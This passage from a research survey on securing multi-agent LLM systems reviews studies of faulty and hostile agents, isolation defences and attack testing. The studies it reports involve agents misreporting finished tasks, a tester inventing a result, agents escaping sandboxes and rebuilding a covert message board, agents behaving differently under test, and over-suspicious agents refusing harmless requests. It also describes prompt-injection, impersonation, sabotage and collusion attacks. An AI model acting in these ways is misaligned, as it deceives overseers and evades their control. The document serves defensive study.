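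### Chains, flat groups and hierarchies

In a chain, each agent passes its work to the next. In a flat group, agents exchange messages as equals. In a hierarchy, one agent assigns work to the others or judges what they produce.

*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared hierarchies, flat groups and chains, using two existing systems of each kind with two to five agents per system. The agents wrote code, solved arithmetic problems with hidden traps, translated sentences and judged which of two chatbot answers was better. One agent in each system was faulty, and the others didn't know. Huang and colleagues either rewrote that agent's instructions so that it would make subtle mistakes, or inserted errors into its messages. Performance, on a scale of 0 to 100, fell by an average of 5.5 points in the hierarchies, 10.5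 in the flat groups and 23.7 in the chains. The loss was largest for code, at 22.6 points, and smallest for translation, at 4.7.

They attribute the advantage of hierarchies to the agent at the top, which sees several answers to the same question and can reject a bad one. The ranking of structures was the same for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and for both kinds of error. But one of the two chains and one of the two flat groups handled only code, the task on which a faulty agent did the most harm, so the comparison may exaggerate the advantage of hierarchies.

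*Smarter Saboteurs, Better Fixers* (McAllister, Abdidizaji and colleagues, 2026), a workshop paper, tests whether chains are fragile in themselves or just lack a way to correct mistakes. It used a chain of agents to solve 164 programming problems. Three agents planned each program, an engineer wrote it and a tester reported on it, but no agent acted on the report. Another version added a fixer, which rewrote the code if the tester found a problem.

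The engineer had instructions to plant subtle bugs, such as a loop that stops one step early. With the smallest Qwen 3.5 model (0.8 billion parameters), the sabotage made no difference, because most of the engineer's code was wrong anyway. With the 27-billion-parameter model, the sabotage cut the share of problems solved from 98% to 44%. Adding the fixer brought the share back to 97%.

Larger models were therefore better at both sabotaging work and repairing it. The instructions described the bugs as a way to test the tester, so the result doesn't show that larger models would agree to openly malicious work. The fixer was always honest, the engineer couldn't adapt to it, and the problems were short. Even so, the experiment suggests that chains are fragile mainly because nobody corrects the work. Huang and colleagues also found that correction helps. In one of their chains, letting the agents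 challenge one another and adding an inspector to check every message together recovered up to 96% of the lost performance.

Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) got a less favourable result for hierarchies in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*. Their attacker was a user who asked for something harmful. The table gives the share of harmful tasks that GPT-4o agents completed. Each design except the first divided the work among four specialists.

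| Design | Browser tasks | Code tasks | Desktop tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 10.0% | 9.4% | 4.5% |
| Hierarchy with a coordinator | 31.0% | 17.5% | 9.1% |
| Chain | 16.0% | 42.5% | 15.9% |
| Flat group | 7.0% | 20.6% | 13.6% |

The chain did worst on code, which fits the other two studies. On browser tasks, however, the hierarchy did worst, which conflicts with them. The difference comes largely from the attacker's position. In Huang and colleagues' hierarchies, the faulty agent was a worker whose mistakes the agent at the top could catch. In Hagag and colleagues' hierarchy, the attacker gave orders to the coordinator, which split them into harmless-looking clicks and keystrokes, so no specialist saw their combined purpose. Every member of the flat group saw the whole task and could refuse it. A coordinator that delegated to a single executor completed only 5% of the harmful browser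 tasks, so the danger came from splitting up the work rather than from delegating it.

Together, the three studies suggest that at least one agent should see the whole task and have the power to stop or correct it, but they don't support a general preference for hierarchies. The choice of model can matter more than the structure. GPT-5.4 completed none of the harmful code tasks in any design, and at most 3% of the browser tasks when Hagag and colleagues varied how the work was divided.

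A coordinator also takes on the mistakes of the agents that read for it. In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted forged information on 22 of 180 facts when it read the documents alone. When the stronger Claude Opus 5 delegated the reading to Haiku, the system accepted forgeries on 20 of the 180, 10.6 percentage points more than when Opus read the documents itself.

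### A purchasing team with one compromised agent

Isolation limits what a bad agent can affect, whether or not anyone checks its work. Jing, Hu and colleagues argue in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) that the system itself should enforce the boundaries between agents, tools and outside content, rather than rely on instructions in a prompt.

Suppose a company uses four agents to buy office equipment. A coordinator takes requests from staff, a reader collects suppliers' quotes, a buyer places orders and a bookkeeper records them. They make 40 purchases a day at $500 each, and the company pays for each order a day later from an account that holds $200,000. An attacker posing as a supplier sends quotes for four purchases a day and hides an instruction in them that gives the attacker control of the reader. Nobody notices for three days. If all four agents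 share one login, the reader can transfer the $200,000 to the attacker.

**Least privilege.** *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines least privilege as giving an agent only the capabilities that its current task requires, and only for as long as it needs them. Taking away an agent's login to an account removes a capability, while telling it not to touch the account does not. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) tested the effect of limiting credentials in 2,000 simulated delegations with 8,100 possible actions. A compromised sub-agent could reach all 8,100 actions when agents passed on their own credentials, but only 1.5 on average when the system issued credentials for the subtask alone.

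Least privilege alone does not protect the purchasing team. The reader can no longer make payments, but it can still tell the buyer to transfer the $200,000, and the buyer may obey.

**Messages as data.** CaMeL, an existing defence, splits an agent into two models. One sees only trusted instructions and writes a program for the task, while the other reads untrusted text but can't use any tools. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) found that protecting every agent this way is not enough. In its example, a planted instruction passed harmlessly through two protected agents as data. The coordinator's program then inserted it into a message to a third agent, which treated the whole message as its instructions and emailed job applicants' details to an outsider.

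One defence gives each message separate channels for instructions and data. Software keeps any text from tools, such as databases or web pages, out of the instruction channel. Averaged over five models, the attack success rate was 12.9% with no protection, 0.2% with each agent protected separately and 0.0% with the two channels. Nearly all the successful attacks on unprotected agents were against GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the attackers adapted to the defence. Protecting each agent reduced success on ordinary professional tasks by about 22 percentage points, and the extra channel reduced it by about 3 more.

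With this protection, the buyer receives a supplier, an item and a price, and ignores any instructions among them. The reader can still send false data. If it invents a winning quote from the fake supplier for every purchase, the attacker gets $60,000 in three days.

**Separate memory.** Agents that share a memory can pick up planted text long after it arrived, and the text stays there even if the operator restarts the agent that read it. If the reader starts each purchase with an empty memory, the attack affects only the 12 purchases for which the fake supplier sends a quote, and the loss falls to $6,000. However, the reader then can't learn from experience. Sharing memory can also help agents spot a harmful pattern, but Hagag and colleagues found that it consistently improved safety in only one of six combinations of structure and task.

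**Rate and spending limits.** Suppose the payment system allows $1,000 a day for all new suppliers combined and holds any orders above that limit until a person approves them. The attacker can get at most two orders a day through, for a total of $3,000 over three days, and can't raise the limit by inventing more suppliers. But fake quotes can use up the limit and shut out genuine new suppliers.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) proves a general version for agents that delegate to one another. Each resource has a damage score from 0 to 1, and each agent has a list of permitted resources and a budget. It can use a resource only if

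damage score ≤ budget − amount already used.

A sub-agent never gets more permissions or budget than its parent has, so it can't reach anything its parent couldn't. The proof covers only a single line of delegation. If a parent gives each of ten sub-agents $1,000 to spend, they can spend $10,000 between them unless they share a total limit.

**Records, quarantine and rollback.** A provenance record shows where each piece of information came from and which agents used it. After an alert, the operator can use the record to quarantine the affected agents and orders so that they have no further effect. The operator can also go further and roll the system back to an earlier state, then repeat the work.

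*Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) compared these responses in workflows spread over three sites. A run counted as clean if no protected action, such as a command to a device, relied on the faulty information after the alert.

| Response to the alert | Clean runs | Healthy work kept without redoing it (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel the faulty agent | 12 of 42 | 94% |
| Cancel everything | 42 of 42 | 0% |
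| Roll back to a checkpoint | 18 of 18 | 16% |
| Quarantine everything the fault reached | 42 of 42 | 83% |
| Block selected actions only | 42 of 42 | 100% |

Cancelling the faulty agent usually failed because other agents had already read its output. Cancelling queued actions wouldn't have helped much, since almost all the harmful actions came from work that had not yet started. Rollback repeated 25 actions in the outside world, which for a purchasing team could mean buying the same desks twice.

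The last method in the table treats the system as a network of possible paths from the affected agents to protected actions. Software estimates how much healthy work each available intervention, such as pausing a task or revoking a permission, would interrupt. It then finds the set of interventions that blocks every path while interrupting the least healthy work, excluding any that would take effect too late. In a real smart-home test with a false calendar entry, this method let an assistant keep answering five of six questions correctly, while full quarantine prevented it from answering at all.

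These results depend on someone raising an alert, and the experiments supplied accurate alerts in most runs. The faults also weren't designed to evade the records. When Zhan and colleagues ran 63 agents at 63 simulated sites, the records arrived 52 to 91 seconds late. Only one of the 22 runs across the larger tests was clean.

In the purchasing team, an alert at the end of the third day would lead the operator to the six orders that relied on the fake supplier's quotes. Two would still be unpaid, so cancelling them would reduce the loss to $2,000. The company's 108 genuine purchases could go ahead.

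| Measures, added in turn | Most the attacker can take in three days | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| None | $200,000 | Everything |
| Least privilege | $200,000 | The buyer obeys the reader's messages |
| Messages as data | $60,000 | False quotes for any purchase |
| Separate memory | $6,000 | False quotes wherever the fake supplier takes part |
| Spending limit | $3,000 | Small thefts, and no room for genuine new suppliers |
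| Records and quarantine | $2,000 | Payments made before the alert |

The amounts are invented, and the reduction attributed to each measure depends on the order in which the measures are introduced. If a spending limit covering every payment to a new recipient had come first, it would have cut the loss to $3,000 immediately.

### Sandboxed markets and circuit breakers

A company can impose such measures on its own agents. In an open population, the market's operator would have to build them into the market itself. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) describes "sandbox economies" of agents, which may be sealed off from the human economy or connected to it. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from Google DeepMind, recommends a middle course in which everything that enters or leaves the market passes through a monitored gateway. A person would check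 payments, code and messages before they affected the outside world.

Tomašev and colleagues call the main difficulty the leakage problem. The market is useful only if it can affect the outside world, but every connection to that world is also a way for harm to get out. Human checkers may also be unable to keep up with the requests.

OpenAI's cybersecurity test in July 2026 shows how isolation can fail. Zhan and colleagues report that the agents used a shared software repository, for which they had legitimate credentials, as a message board. OpenAI stopped the experiments and wiped the repository, but within two days newly started agents had built another board.

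Tomašev and colleagues would also divide the market into smaller ones. For example, an agent in the part that runs code could call an agent in the part that holds data only through a slow, monitored gateway. This is in tension with the robust networks described earlier, which need many links between groups.

Tomašev and colleagues propose circuit breakers that would automatically slow or stop trading at signs of trouble, such as a sudden jump in transactions or one group taking over a resource. The mildest response would raise fees or limit the request rate for a few agents, and the strongest would pause all non-essential activity. An attacker who knew the trigger could stay below it or set it off on purpose to shut the market down. The proposal would keep the details of monitoring secret from the agents.

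*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) describes the kind of cascade that a circuit breaker is meant to stop. In the 2010 Flash Crash, traders amplified a shock that none of them had caused alone, even though they were responding correctly to the information they had. Language-model trading agents tend to follow one another, which could make such cascades more likely.

The Google DeepMind proposal contains no experiments, and the evidence from elsewhere is thin. Simulated markets show the kinds of behaviour a sandbox would have to contain. In *BazaarBench*, agents earned more by misbehaving, averaging $33 a week under adversarial instructions and $20 under ordinary ones. Sellers in *Agent Bazaar* (2026) undercut one another until prices fell below cost. The nearest thing to a real trial is Anthropic's *Project Deal*, a one-week marketplace in which agents bought and sold on behalf of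 employees in the company's San Francisco office. It studied how agents trade, and a week among colleagues reveals little about how to contain hostile strangers. Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, a call for research proposals, still lists circuit breakers, limits on how fast agents act and realistic test environments among the topics that need work.

### If the coordinator or checker is compromised

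Many of these designs protect the group from its ordinary members by giving more power to a coordinator. *OMNI-LEAK* (2026) notes that a compromised worker can do only limited harm if it doesn't know which other agents exist, whereas the coordinator sees the whole system. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) warns that an attacker who takes over the coordinator can influence many agents below it. Huang and colleagues found a modest effect of this kind when they compared faulty agents within the same chain. The chain scored 26.8 on code with a faulty programmer and 22.0 with a faulty product manager, who hands out the work.

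If the attacker in the purchasing example took over the coordinator instead of the reader, separate channels for instructions and data would not help, because the buyer is supposed to obey the coordinator. The limit on new suppliers would still hold if the payment system enforced it and the coordinator couldn't change it. But the attacker could still order large quantities of unwanted goods from established suppliers, so the company would also need an overall spending limit.

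A checker can fail without being hostile. In McAllister and colleagues' tests with models of at least 9 billion parameters, 19 acts of sabotage got past the tester and fixer. In seven of them, the tester approved the code, once after inventing a successful test result. In 11, it reported a problem but the fixer's code still failed. In the last case, the program that decided whether to call the fixer searched the tester's report for "NO_ISSUES", found it in a recommendation for further checks, and let the bug through.

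An attacker can also write text to mislead the checker. Huang and colleagues added a comment to faulty code saying that the bug was fixed, and all six systems accepted the code. Testing the code by running it would avoid this particular trick, because comments don't change what a program does.

A hostile fixer would be more dangerous than a hostile tester because it makes the final changes to the code. In the purchasing team, a hostile checker that can only block orders could stop all purchases, but one that can also edit them could send money to the attacker. It is therefore safer if the checker can only block an order and the buyer prepares a new one, which must pass the same check.

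Checkers running on different models can vote on decisions that need judgement, though this has the same limits as any other vote. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that independent bodies should supply the AI judges for a market and test them strictly, since someone may try to manipulate the judges too.

Adding checkers to watch other checkers still leaves some component that has to be trusted. Airlock, for instance, relies on its coordinator and on the record-keeping software at each site. The company can at least keep the trusted part small and free of language models. A spending limit needs only a few lines of ordinary code that compare two numbers. A planted message can't make that code raise the limit, although an attacker could still exploit a conventional flaw in the payment system.

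## How is a population tested with hostile agents inside it?

To find out how a system copes with hostile members, testers have to add some and measure the result. A proof that a design tolerates f Byzantine members covers only the properties stated in it, and it applies to the design, not the program that implements it. A trial with only honest agents doesn't show how the program handles an attack, because none of them will do what an attacker would do.

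### Proven designs that stopped working

*Making Byzantine Fault Tolerant Systems Tolerate Byzantine Faults* (Clement, Wong and colleagues, 2009) tested PBFT and three newer systems with and without faulty participants. PBFT handled 61,710 requests per second when everyone behaved correctly, but none when a single client sent faulty requests.

The tested version of PBFT used short authentication codes, which are faster to compute than signatures. Each client request carried a separate code for every server. The faulty client sent a valid code for the primary but invalid codes for the backups, so the primary kept proposing requests that the backups couldn't verify. By design, the group should have replaced the primary after a delay and continued slowly. Instead, it replaced one primary after another, and the experiment never finished. Throughput also dropped to zero in Zyzzyva, a faster protocol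 related to PBFT, because the prototype lacked part of the code for resolving such disputes.

A hostile primary could do nearly as much damage by waiting to act until just before the timer that would trigger its replacement ran out. The table gives the requests handled per second when the primary delayed each proposal.

| Delay | PBFT | Zyzzyva | Aardvark |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61,710 | 65,999 | 38,667 |
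| 1 millisecond | 5,041 | 27,776 | 38,542 |
| 10 milliseconds | 4,853 | 5,029 | 37,340 |
| 100 milliseconds | 1,097 | Crashed | 37,903 |

In Aardvark, Clement and colleagues' own design, members require the primary to maintain at least 90% of the best recent speed, and they gradually raise that requirement until they replace the primary.

The slow primary didn't violate PBFT's proven guarantees, since the system accepted nothing false and still replied eventually. In *Prime*, Amir, Coan and colleagues (2009) likewise warn that a system can be both safe and live yet too slow to be useful under attack. Tests should therefore check for a minimum speed as well as safety and liveness.

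### Two copies with one identity

Developers who write attacks by hand tend to think of the ones they designed the system to withstand. *Twins* (Bano, Sonnino and colleagues, 2020) avoids this problem without any malicious code. It runs two ordinary copies of one member, with the same identity and signing keys. Each copy follows the rules, but the two receive different messages and act on them separately. To the other members, they look like one member that contradicts itself.

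Running two copies of the same member, called twins, reproduces three common kinds of Byzantine behaviour. Twins that lead a round may send conflicting proposals. If one twin votes and the other has no record of it, the member may vote twice. A twin that missed an earlier round has no record of any commitment the member made in it.

The test software controls which messages get through. Suppose there are four members, A to D, and A has a twin, A′. The correct quorum is three. Bano and colleagues lowered it to two in DiemBFT, the voting software of the Diem payment system, to see whether their test would detect the error. The test tried splits such as A and B on one side and A′, C and D on the other. With a quorum of two, each side can approve a different payment, whereas a quorum of three allows only the second side to approve anything. The test ran 14 scenarios in 20 seconds, and six ended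 in conflicting decisions.

Bano and colleagues also gave twins to two of the four members, which is more than the design is meant to tolerate. Members made conflicting decisions in 8 of 62 scenarios. If there had been no conflicts, the test would probably have been too weak to find anything.

The unaltered DiemBFT showed no errors. The software can run 44 million scenarios a day, but even at that rate it can test only small groups thoroughly. Five running copies can split into two sides in 15 ways, so seven rounds allow 15⁷, or about 171 million, scenarios, which would take four days to run. With three sides, it would take 139 days. With seven members, two of them twinned, and a choice of leader in each round, running every scenario would take more than 500 million years, so the software has to test a sample.

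Bano and colleagues think small groups can expose most flaws of this kind. They reproduced several published attacks with four or five members and fewer than a dozen rounds, including one that exploited a flaw in Zyzzyva that had gone unnoticed for 11 years. But they already knew the flaws and wrote those scenarios by hand, which is easier than discovering unknown flaws.

Twins would probably have missed both failures that Clement and colleagues found. One began with a client, while Twins copies servers, and the other depended on precise delays, which Twins doesn't model. In a system of language-model agents, Twins is suited to testing the ordinary software that collects and counts votes, but it doesn't test whether a hostile agent can persuade the others to change their votes.

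### A test procedure

A test of a population of agents can combine these ideas with the threat model described at the start:

1. **State the property.** "At least 95% of answers are right with up to three hostile members out of 11" is something a test can check. The statement should also say how quickly answers must arrive and what the attackers know.
2. **Measure the all-honest baseline.** Agents fail at some tasks without any attacker. It helps to measure this with the defence switched on as well as off, since a defence can change the results even when everyone is honest.
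3. **Raise the hostile share.** Replace honest members one at a time, so that the group stays the same size, and continue past the claimed bound. If nothing breaks there, the attackers are probably too weak.
4. **Vary position and collusion.** Try a hostile worker, coordinator and checker, and put attackers at both the centre and the edge of the network. Let them act separately, then under common direction.
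5. **Let the attacker adapt.** Tell it how the defence works, show it the results of its attempts and let it revise them. Record how many attempts it had.
6. **Report the worst case and the average.** Give the number of runs and the list of attackers tried.

The third step can show that the useful limit is lower than the theoretical one. Suppose 11 agents answer yes-or-no questions by majority vote. Each honest agent is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others, and hostile agents always vote for the wrong answer.

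| Hostile members | Wrong group answers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03% |
| 1 | 0.2% |
| 2 | 0.8% |
| 3 | 3.8% |
| 4 | 15% |
| 5 | 47% |
| 6 | 100% |

The group has an honest majority with up to five hostile members, but it can tolerate only three if it has to be right 95% of the time.

A defence that seems to work can fail once the attacker adapts, as happened with the fixed trust scores described earlier. SecMAS, which picks the answer most like the others, was tested against an attacker that could adapt, so the evidence for it is stronger.

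An average over different attacks can also mislead. If nine attacks always fail and a tenth succeeds 60% of the time, the average success rate is 6%, but a real attacker would use the tenth. The result for the most successful attack needs checking too, because some attacks do well by luck. Suppose 20 attacks each have a true success rate of 5%, and a tester runs each one 20 times. There is a 79% chance that at least one appears to succeed at least 15% of the time. Rerunning the most successful attack on new tasks corrects for this.

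### What 300 clean runs establish

Suppose a system survives 300 independent attacks without a failure. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of such a clean record would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9%.

If 300 test runs produce no failures, the tester can say with about 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. After n runs without a failure, the upper limit is about 3/n, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 such runs. Running ten tasks 30 times each gives weaker evidence than running 300 different tasks once, because repeated runs of the same task are likely to have related results.

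The limit applies only to attackers like those in the test. Even a failure rate just under 1% may be unsafe, because an attacker who can try 100 times against a 1% rate has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

Running more random tests doesn't solve the problem, because an attacker doesn't choose scenarios at random. A flaw that appears in one scenario in a billion has a 96% chance of going undetected in 44 million random tests, but an attacker who knows about it can set up that scenario.

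### Six attacks on teams of four

*TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) provides a standard set of attacks for comparing systems of language-model agents. It has 300 adversarial tasks and 100 harmless ones in education, finance, healthcare, law and news. Each field has a team of four agents. The legal team, for example, has one agent each for research, case analysis, drafting and compliance. The researchers tested ten models using AutoGen and CrewAI, two toolkits for building such teams.

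The table gives average attack success rates for the ten models in AutoGen. Each range covers three ways of organising the team: a central coordinator, fixed turns, and agents that choose who goes next.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | Adds a malicious instruction to the user's request | 68–81% |
| Impersonation | Claims that someone in authority approved the request | 78–82% |
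| Indirect prompt injection | Hides an instruction in what a tool returns | 27–56% |
| Byzantine agent | Makes one agent give false or useless output | 44–47% |
| Contradicting agents | Makes two agents give conflicting advice | 10–23% |
| Colluding agents | Makes two agents work together towards a harmful goal | 3–13% |

The figure for collusion is low because an attack counted as successful only if both colluders carried out their part. At least one of them did so in 10–48% of cases, depending on the model and team. The figure for Byzantine agents may be too high, because a failed task counted as a success for the attacker and some teams did badly without any attack. With GPT-4 and fixed turns, for instance, a team correctly used only 31% of the tools that the harmless tasks required.

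TAMAS combines safety and usefulness into an Effective Robustness Score. For each attack, the researchers work out the percentage of cases in which the team refuses at once (R₁), refuses partway through (R₂), goes along but fails to do the harm (R₃), or does the harm (R₄). The safety score is

R₁ + 0.5R₂ − 0.5R₃ − R₄.

They rescale this to run from 0 to 100 and average it over the six attacks to get S. P is the average percentage of required tools that the team uses correctly on harmless tasks. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two:

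ERS = 2SP / (S + P).

GPT-4o with a central coordinator had an S of 36.5 and a P of 79, which have a harmonic mean of about 50. The harmonic mean is low unless both numbers are fairly high, so a team can't score well by refusing everything.

The safety score counts a failed attack as half a success for the attacker. In the collusion tests with a coordinator, colluders succeeded only 4% of the time, but no team refused anything, so these teams score about −52 on the original scale of −100 to 100. The honest agents may have had nothing to refuse. Combined scores also varied a lot between toolkits. Llama-3.1-8B scored 22 in AutoGen with fixed turns and 81 in CrewAI with a similar arrangement, largely because it refused more often in CrewAI. The separate success rates are therefore more informative than the combined score. All of these results come from models that are now old.

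### A malicious model in the group

The agents in TAMAS turned hostile because of changes to their instructions or to the text they read. In *Among Us*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026) also trained models to be malicious. They started with five versions of a small Qwen model, each specialised in a different subject, and added a sixth that gave wrong or unsafe answers. They made the malicious model in four ways: with instructions, by altering its internal activity as it ran, by training it on bad answers, and by rewarding it for bad behaviour.

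The damage depended on how the models worked together. One system used a router, which sends each question to a single model, and its score on a test of school mathematics fell from 74% to 26%. A debate among the models stayed at about 65% against the same kind of attacker. If a router picks the malicious model, no other model checks the answer, whereas models in a debate see one another's work. Averaged over all ten tests, the worst attack lowered that router's performance by 35% and the debate's by 5%.

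Malicious instructions were a fairly weak attack, cutting the performance of the routing systems by about 3% on average, compared with 12% when the malicious model had undergone the reversed reward training. Adding more malicious models generally increased the damage. With five, performance fell by 59% on the mathematics test and by 88% on a test of whether models refuse requests they should not fulfil.

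Yang and colleagues then tried three defences. In one, the models helped to avoid or exclude suspicious members. In the other two, an outside supervisor scored each model's first answer and disabled the lowest scorers. On average, the defences restored performance to 95.31% of its original level. The supervisors did somewhat better than the models on their own, but performance on one safety test recovered only to about 89%.

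For comparison with the 95.31% figure, the published results imply that the same groups kept about 84% of their original performance with no defence, if any score above the original counts as 100%. The defences therefore recovered roughly 70% of the lost performance. Some groups with a supervisor also scored above their original level. One scored 64% on a coding test before the malicious model joined, and 88% afterwards with a supervisor. Some of the recovery may therefore have come from disabling weak honest models. Testing the groups with a supervisor but no malicious model would have shown whether it did.

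Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the attackers they tested may not represent adaptive ones. A model that gave a good first answer and misled the others afterwards could pass the supervisor's check.

### Twenty researchers and six agents

In a live test, people can look for weaknesses that nobody listed in advance. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) invited twenty AI researchers to spend two weeks trying to break six agents. Four of the agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine, memory and email account, and could talk to people and other agents on Discord, a chat service. The agents could also run commands and change their own instructions.

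The researchers documented eleven cases of harmful or risky behaviour. In one, an agent refused to give a stranger the social security number in an email, but disclosed it when the stranger asked for the whole email. Other agents claimed to have finished tasks when they had not. One reported deleting a secret, but its owner could still see the email that contained it. A tester should therefore check the state of the system instead of relying on what the agents report.

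Several attacks worked only after repeated attempts. When an outsider took the owner's display name, an agent noticed that the account's permanent ID was wrong. Several researchers failed to impersonate the owner until one opened a new private channel, where the agent had no record of the earlier attempts. There it accepted the false name and deleted its own memory files. Testers who stopped after the first few failures would have recorded this attack as unsuccessful.

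Another researcher persuaded an agent called Ash to follow a shared "constitution", then edited it to add harmful instructions. Ash refused about half of them at first. The researcher reworded the refused instructions, sometimes using Ash's own explanation of the refusal, and Ash eventually complied every time. A test with fixed wording would have given an attack success rate of about 50%. Ash also sent the document to other agents unprompted.

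Some attacks failed. One agent refused more than 14 variations of a request that used fake signs of authority, and it wouldn't pass a disguised malicious message on to other agents. Shapira and colleagues didn't document every failed attempt or try to estimate failure rates, so their results show that these weaknesses exist but not how common they are.

The setup also made attacks easier because the researchers deliberately gave untrusted people direct access to the agents, which the developers of OpenClaw, the software that ran the agents, advise against. People also started most of the agents' actions, so the test shows less about how a hostile agent would influence others. Microsoft Research's platform of more than 100 agents was better suited to studying that influence, but it also produced examples rather than rates.

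### Paying people to break the system

ARIA, a British research funding agency, is building an Arena where attackers will have a financial reason to keep attacking. At this physical site in the UK, AI agents will run organisations in a small economy, making payments, operating machines and selling real products. Some teams will compete to run successful organisations, and ARIA will reward others for finding and demonstrating weaknesses. The Arena should open in early 2027, somewhat later than ARIA first planned.

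ARIA's *Request for Proposal* (2026), published in March, describes draft rules that may change. Each agent would receive a task and a set of security policies, such as not leaking certain data. ARIA would score usefulness and security separately and plot both on one graph, which would show when an agent is secure but useless because it never communicates. The draft also proposes £250,000 in prizes per quarter and a grand prize of £1 million per season.

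Under the draft rules, attackers would earn points for making another agent break its security policy, but not for stopping it from completing its task. This would leave out attacks like the one that halted PBFT. Separate prizes for delaying or blocking other organisations would cover them.

ARIA expects some participants to attack the Arena itself by trying to escape the test environment, steal other teams' strategies or use Sybil identities to manipulate the rankings. Any of these could distort the results, so the operators will need to defend against them.

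### How far the results carry

Many published tests use attackers that follow a script or a simple prompt, and such attackers are often weak. Kavathekar and colleagues tried a hostile agent that relied only on persuasion, and it failed with every model and team. They suggest that current agents resist persuasion fairly well. It is at least as likely that their persuader was weak, since attackers in the experiments on stubbornness described earlier did talk honest agents out of correct answers. Models trained to be helpful may also stop sabotaging a task partway through, so a tester should check that the hostile members behaved as intended.

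A small test group can be enough to find a logical error in a voting protocol, but it usually misses rare failures. TAMAS used four agents per team, *Among Us* usually used six models, and *Agents of Chaos* had six agents. If an agent has a 0.1% chance of falling for a message, 100 runs with six agents have only a 45% chance of producing at least one failure. In a population of 5,000 agents that all receive the message, at least one failure is almost certain.

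A small group also can't show how far a message would spread, because the message soon runs out of new agents to reach. Testers can estimate how often agents comply with the message and how many others they contact, then use the threshold from the section on spread to judge whether it would keep spreading in a larger group. They can also repeat the test with, say, 5, 20 and 80 agents and see whether the damage grows faster than the group.

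Some behaviour may appear only at a much larger scale. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes the message-board episode in OpenAI's cybersecurity test as days of sustained, coordinated work, which a test of one or six agents would not have shown. The agents had also escaped their test environments and reached the internet through a service they could access. Large tests therefore need strong isolation, even when nobody has told the agents to be hostile.

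Agents may behave differently if they suspect a test. In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher emailed two agents, claiming to be their owner and saying that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Both refused to cooperate, and one added that if this was a test of "whether I'll fall for social engineering", it wouldn't. An agent that suspects a test may resist an attack that would otherwise succeed. A hostile agent could behave well until it believed the test was over. Testers can make the setting more realistic, mix attacks into ordinary work, and report separately any runs in which an agent mentions a test. Separate reporting will still miss agents that suspect a test without mentioning it.

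## What does tolerance cost, and can agents be too suspicious?

Defences against hostile members have drawbacks even when every member is honest. Some are easy to count, such as extra servers or the extra model calls agents make to check one another's answers. A loss of cooperation is easier to overlook. An agent told to distrust strange messages may refuse a colleague's strange but reasonable request, and a test that counts only successful attacks won't show this.

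### The multi-agent security tax

Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, measured how four defences affected security and cooperation. They simulated a chemistry laboratory with seven agents, including a manager and an engineer that handled the lab's robot. After the agents had begun an ordinary research task, the attacker sent a malicious instruction to one of the agents other than the manager and engineer. The attack succeeded if an agent then made the robot cause an explosion. Often several agents passed the instruction along before that happened, usually rewording it.

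The researchers gave each defence to all seven agents:

- Passive instructions told the agents to beware of suspicious messages.
- Active instructions also told them to stop such messages from spreading.
- A passive "vaccine" was a false memory of refusing an unrelated malicious request.
- An active vaccine was a false memory of refusing such a request and then warning the other agents.

Peigné and colleagues tested each defence against 36 attacks on each of five OpenAI models. In a separate test with 5,400 trials, they sent agents harmless but unusual requests and recorded how many the agents carried out.

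| Defence | Runs without an explosion | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instructions | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instructions | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The instructions made the group safer but much less cooperative, while the vaccines had no measurable effect on cooperation. The active vaccine also had the best security result, though its lead over the instructions is small enough to be due to chance. Results for single models were more extreme. With either kind of instruction, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o never caused an explosion, but the share of harmless requests it accepted fell from 92% to 26% with passive instructions and to 17% with active ones. GPT-3.5-turbo was less safe with instructions than without them.

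Whether the price is worth paying depends on how common attacks are. Active instructions prevented about 11 successes per 100 attacks and caused about 26 extra refusals per 100 harmless requests. If agents receive 100 unusual but harmless requests for every attack, each success prevented costs about 240 refusals. That may be a bargain if the attack would blow up a laboratory, but not if it would only pass off a worn coat as new. (The comparison is rough, because an attack affects the whole group and a request goes to one agent.)

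*A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) uses the term "multi-agent security tax" more broadly, for any loss of efficiency or performance from tighter controls and monitoring. Structural defences can also cause such losses, as Peters-Gill and colleagues found when they protected each agent against planted instructions.

The vaccines are evidence that a defence needn't reduce cooperation. An example of a malicious request may help an agent more than a general warning, which leaves it to guess what counts as suspicious. But Peigné and colleagues used simple attacks in a single setting, on models that are now old, and none of the attackers adapted to the vaccines. How often agents accept odd requests is also a rough measure of how well they work together.

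How much a group loses when its agents stop cooperating depends on the task. In August 2026 Anthropic reported an experiment in which 45 agents shared a forum while looking for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. With Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws while processing 27 million tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. Separate agents, each assigned its own part of the code, found 21 flaws while processing 6.5 million tokens. About half of the group's flaws were outside the assigned parts, and excluding those, the two methods found similar numbers of flaws per token. Agents too wary to talk to one another would therefore have lost little on this task.

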